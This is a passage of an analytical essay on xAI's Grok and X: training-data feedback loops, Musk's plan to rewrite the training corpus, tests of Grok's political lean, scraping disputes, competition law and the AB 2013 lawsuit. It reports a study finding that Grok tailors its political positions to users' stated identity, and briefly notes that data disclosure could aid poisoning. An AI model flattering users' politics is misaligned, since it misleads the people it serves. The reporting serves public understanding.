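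The evidence so far fits both arguments. After the July 2025 incidents, xAI quickly told Grok not to rely on the opinions of earlier versions, but the damage from those incidents was public and immediate, so even a company that ignored slow damage would have acted. X also scores posts for "slop", which shows some interest in quality, though not necessarily in the quality of training data.

### The plan to rewrite the training data

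In June 2025 Musk announced that he wanted to change the training data, whereas the comparison so far has assumed that the owner wants data that reflect what people write. As Axios reported in *Elon Musk wants to put his thumb on the AI scale* (2025), he wrote that xAI would use Grok 3.5, which it might call Grok 4, to "rewrite the entire corpus of human knowledge, adding missing information and deleting errors", and then retrain on the result. He argued that models trained on uncorrected data contain too much "garbage", and had earlier complained that Grok was "parroting legacy media", according to The Decoder.

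xAI already used synthetic data, including for Grok 3, as Business Today noted in *Too much garbage* (2025). The difference was in scale, because here Grok would write the whole corpus. In the simplest theory from Dohmatob and colleagues, the lasting error from synthetic text grows with the square of the synthetic share. At the Grok account's estimated 0.4 percent of X's new tokens, that square is 0.000016. For a fully rewritten corpus it is 1, which is 62,500 times as large. A careful rewrite stays closer to human text than a fresh reply does, but it would have to be very much closer to make up for that.

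There is a reasonable case for rewriting some web text, which is full of mistakes, duplicates and advertising. *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* found that rephrased text was the most useful kind of synthetic data.

For disputed history or politics, though, Grok's training and xAI's instructions would determine what counts as an error. If xAI trained the next model only on text Grok had corrected, the training data would contain no other source to check the corrections against. Keeping the original text in the training data would reduce this risk and make mistakes easier to undo.

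There is no public sign that xAI carried out the plan in full. It released Grok 4 on 9 July 2025, less than three weeks after the announcement, which left little time to rewrite a corpus and pretrain on it. The closest published result is Grokipedia. In one example from *Grokipedia stretches the US political spectrum* (2026), Wikipedia neutrally reports that Ohio's governor signed an abortion ban, while Grokipedia introduces him as "a longstanding pro-life advocate".

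Musk also asked X's users for "divisive facts" to train Grok on, by which he meant things that are politically incorrect but true. Many of the replies were false. PolitiFact found claims that second-hand smoke isn't real, that Michelle Obama is a man and that COVID-19 vaccines caused millions of unexplained deaths. xAI may have thrown these out, but it has not disclosed which suggestions it used, if any. Even the true ones would be an unrepresentative sample, since they came from people who follow Musk closely enough to answer him. Picking the suggestions with the most likes would have made the sample more one-sided.

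### Measurements of Grok's political lean

The New York Times tested Grok on 41 political questions. By 11 July 2025, more than half of Grok's answers had moved to the right, particularly those about government and the economy, according to The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers*. About a third had moved to the left, mostly on social issues such as abortion and discrimination, according to FlowingData's *Grok chatbot reflects political bias and Elon Musk's preferences* (2025). Musk could therefore influence Grok's politics without fully controlling them.

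Many of these changes came from the system prompt, which takes almost no effort to edit. In July 2025, for instance, xAI told Grok to assume that media viewpoints are biased, as Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025) reported in *Users accuse Elon Musk's Grok of a rightward tilt*. But a Grok 4 prompt reproduced in *Don't Change My View* (2025) let the model ignore users' demands for a partisan answer and take a "truth-seeking, non-partisan viewpoint" instead.

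The platform loop could make the effects of a temporary prompt last. At the autumn 2025 rate, Grok would post about 9.4 million replies in 30 days, about 3.5 million of them in political conversations. If xAI later trained on those replies, the new model could learn the slant of a prompt that xAI had already deleted, though nobody has shown that this has happened.

Later tests suggest a more complicated pattern than a steady move to the right. *PoliticsBench* (2026) tested eight models in 20 role-play scenarios and scored them from −100 (most conservative) to +100 (most liberal). Seven models scored between 19 and 39. Grok averaged −7.8, but its answers varied so much more between scenarios that its average was not significantly different from zero. These results give some support to Musk's complaint that chatbots lean left, but they also suggest that Grok is not simply conservative.

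A test that records only a chatbot's average position can also miss how it treats different users and how that treatment changes between versions. Timoneda ran 7,500 conversations with six AI systems, in which scripted users revealed a randomly assigned political identity before asking about a subject. On abortion, Grok 3 adapted its position to both liberal and conservative users. Grok 4.3 still did so for conservatives but gave liberals centrist answers. Grok 4.3 also adapted to conservative users on gun control, a subject those users had not mentioned before.

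Timoneda points out that outsiders usually cannot tell whether such behavior comes from training, the prompt or a filter. The platform loop is one possible cause among many. Republicans were much more likely than Democrats to ask Grok for fact-checks on X in 2025, so a model trained on reactions to its replies might learn to agree with conservatives in particular. But xAI could have produced the same pattern by choosing different post-training examples.

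The wording of a test also affects its results. *Templated or fully synthetic?* (2026) tested Grok 4.3 with neutral requests on political subjects, some built from fixed templates and others written by a language model. On the study's scale, the answers averaged 0.36 away from neutral for the templated requests and 0.05 for the model-written ones. GPT-5.4 mini showed a similar gap. A small difference between two versions of Grok could therefore reflect a change in the questions.

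Supporters of Musk's approach can argue that every developer makes political choices in training, and that a chatbot with different leanings gives people an alternative. The stronger objection is about accountability. Timoneda notes that whoever controls these choices can change them without notice and faces no outside check on the political content. Musk controls enough votes at SpaceX to decide matters that need shareholder approval, so other investors could not force a different policy on him. He also controls the chatbot, its training data and the X feed where people might argue with it.

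### Keeping other companies out

X's ban on training by other developers protects Grok's advantage, but it has been hard to enforce in court against companies that copy public pages. In 2023, X sued Bright Data, which sells data collected from websites. A federal judge in California dismissed X's original complaint in May 2024, reasoning that X does not own its users' posts and could not use its terms of service to create a private copyright system for them. Meta had lost a similar case against Bright Data that January, when another judge found that Meta's terms did not cover collecting public data without logging in.

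X has legitimate reasons to object to scraping. It pays to store and serve the posts, heavy scraping can slow the site, and people who delete a post can't make a scraper delete its copy. SpaceX also warns that competitors may try to copy Grok by training on its output, and Grok's public replies would be convenient material for that.

One objection to X reserving posts for its own model is that the people who wrote them receive nothing, and most of them joined before Grok existed. xAI itself trains on public material from elsewhere, and copyright owners are suing the group over the works it used. The restriction also makes the feedback loop harder to study, because independent researchers need large samples of posts to estimate how much AI text X contains.

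A platform can instead license its data to AI companies, as Reddit does. Before its share listing in 2024, Reddit disclosed data contracts worth $203 million in total, and Reuters reported that Google was paying about $60 million a year. Reddit also restricts scraping, and it sued Anthropic in June 2025 for allegedly taking posts without permission.

Google licenses Reddit's data, so if bots took over Reddit, Google could ask for a lower price or decline to renew. Reddit would then see polluted data reduce its revenue. xAI gets X's posts from within its own group, so no outside buyer would pay less if their quality fell. Selling licenses might therefore help X monitor its own data. But a deal like Google's would add only about 2 percent to the AI segment's 2025 revenue, and it would give a competitor the data that SpaceX presents as one of Grok's main advantages.

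### Competition law

Competition authorities could object to common ownership on the grounds that the platform denies rivals an important source of data or favors its own chatbot. X clearly denies rivals some data. The evidence on favoritism is mixed, because X promotes Grok throughout its app but also allowed Perplexity's bot to answer fact-checking requests in public threads during 2025.

The European Union has stricter rules for Meta than for X. The Digital Markets Act bars companies designated as "gatekeepers" from combining personal data from different services without users' consent. The European Commission has designated Meta as a gatekeeper, but decided in October 2024 that X was not an important enough route between businesses and their customers to qualify. The act has not prevented Meta from training on posts. In May 2025, an appeals court in Cologne took the preliminary view that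 putting public posts from Facebook and Instagram into a training set did not combine data in the way the act prohibits.

Access for rival chatbots may be a bigger problem for Meta. In December 2025, the European Commission opened an antitrust investigation into whether Meta's rules unfairly kept other companies' AI assistants off WhatsApp.

xAI and X have themselves argued that exclusive access to users' data can harm competition. They sued Apple and OpenAI in August 2025, partly on the ground that building ChatGPT into the iPhone's software gave OpenAI a supply of user prompts that rivals could not get. The cases differ in important ways, since Apple and OpenAI are separate companies and the iPhone has far more users than X. Still, a rival could use much the same reasoning about Grok's access to posts.

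### Disclosure and the California case

If outsiders can't examine X's data, disclosure rules are their main way to learn what xAI trains on. California's training data law, AB 2013, took effect on 1 January 2026. It requires developers to publish a summary covering twelve topics, according to Chambers' *Trade Secrets 2026* (2026).

xAI sued three days before the law took effect. It called the law a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime" and argued that its data sets are "valuable precisely because they are not public", as Bloomberg Government reported in *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025). The company bases its claims on the First, Fifth and Fourteenth Amendments to the US Constitution, according to IAPP's *xAI v. Bonta*. In substance, it argues that the state is forcing it to speak, taking its property and enforcing a vague law.

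The trade-secret argument has some merit. A competitor that knew which sources xAI had found useful, and in what amounts, could skip expensive experiments. Detailed disclosure could also help people who want to poison the data, since they would know where to plant their text.

Judge Jesus Bernal refused to block the law on 4 March 2026. He found that xAI had not yet shown it was likely to win on its free speech or other constitutional claims, according to Insurance Journal's *xAI Loses Bid to Halt California AI Data Disclosure Law* (2026). The ruling did not end the case, PPC Land noted in *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law* (2026). Moreno (2026) reported in *X.AI Urges 9th Circ. To Block Calif. AI Data Disclosure Law* that xAI appealed and called the decision "flawed from top to bottom".

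Several groups filed briefs supporting California in July. The Knight Institute argued in *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) that large companies "gatekeep" information about how their systems work, and that the public needs this information to make informed decisions. Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology, together with 28 scholars and civil society groups, also backed the state in *Brief of Amici Curiae* (2026). On its page about the case, *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)* (2026), CAIDP objects that xAI is claiming trade-secret protection for material it obtained from other people. CAIDP also says that Anthropic and OpenAI are already working to comply, and it expected the appeals court to rule later in 2026.

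xAI's own conduct in Europe weakens its argument. Its published summary for the EU names X as a source, so the company evidently can describe its data in general terms without giving away everything valuable about them. It could answer that it had to comply to sell Grok in Europe, and that California's law might require more detail.

If California won, outsiders would learn only a little about the platform loop. Like the EU form, the law covers synthetic data but not how many public posts a developer collected from its own chatbot, so xAI could comply without revealing Grok's share. A regulator would have to request that figure separately.
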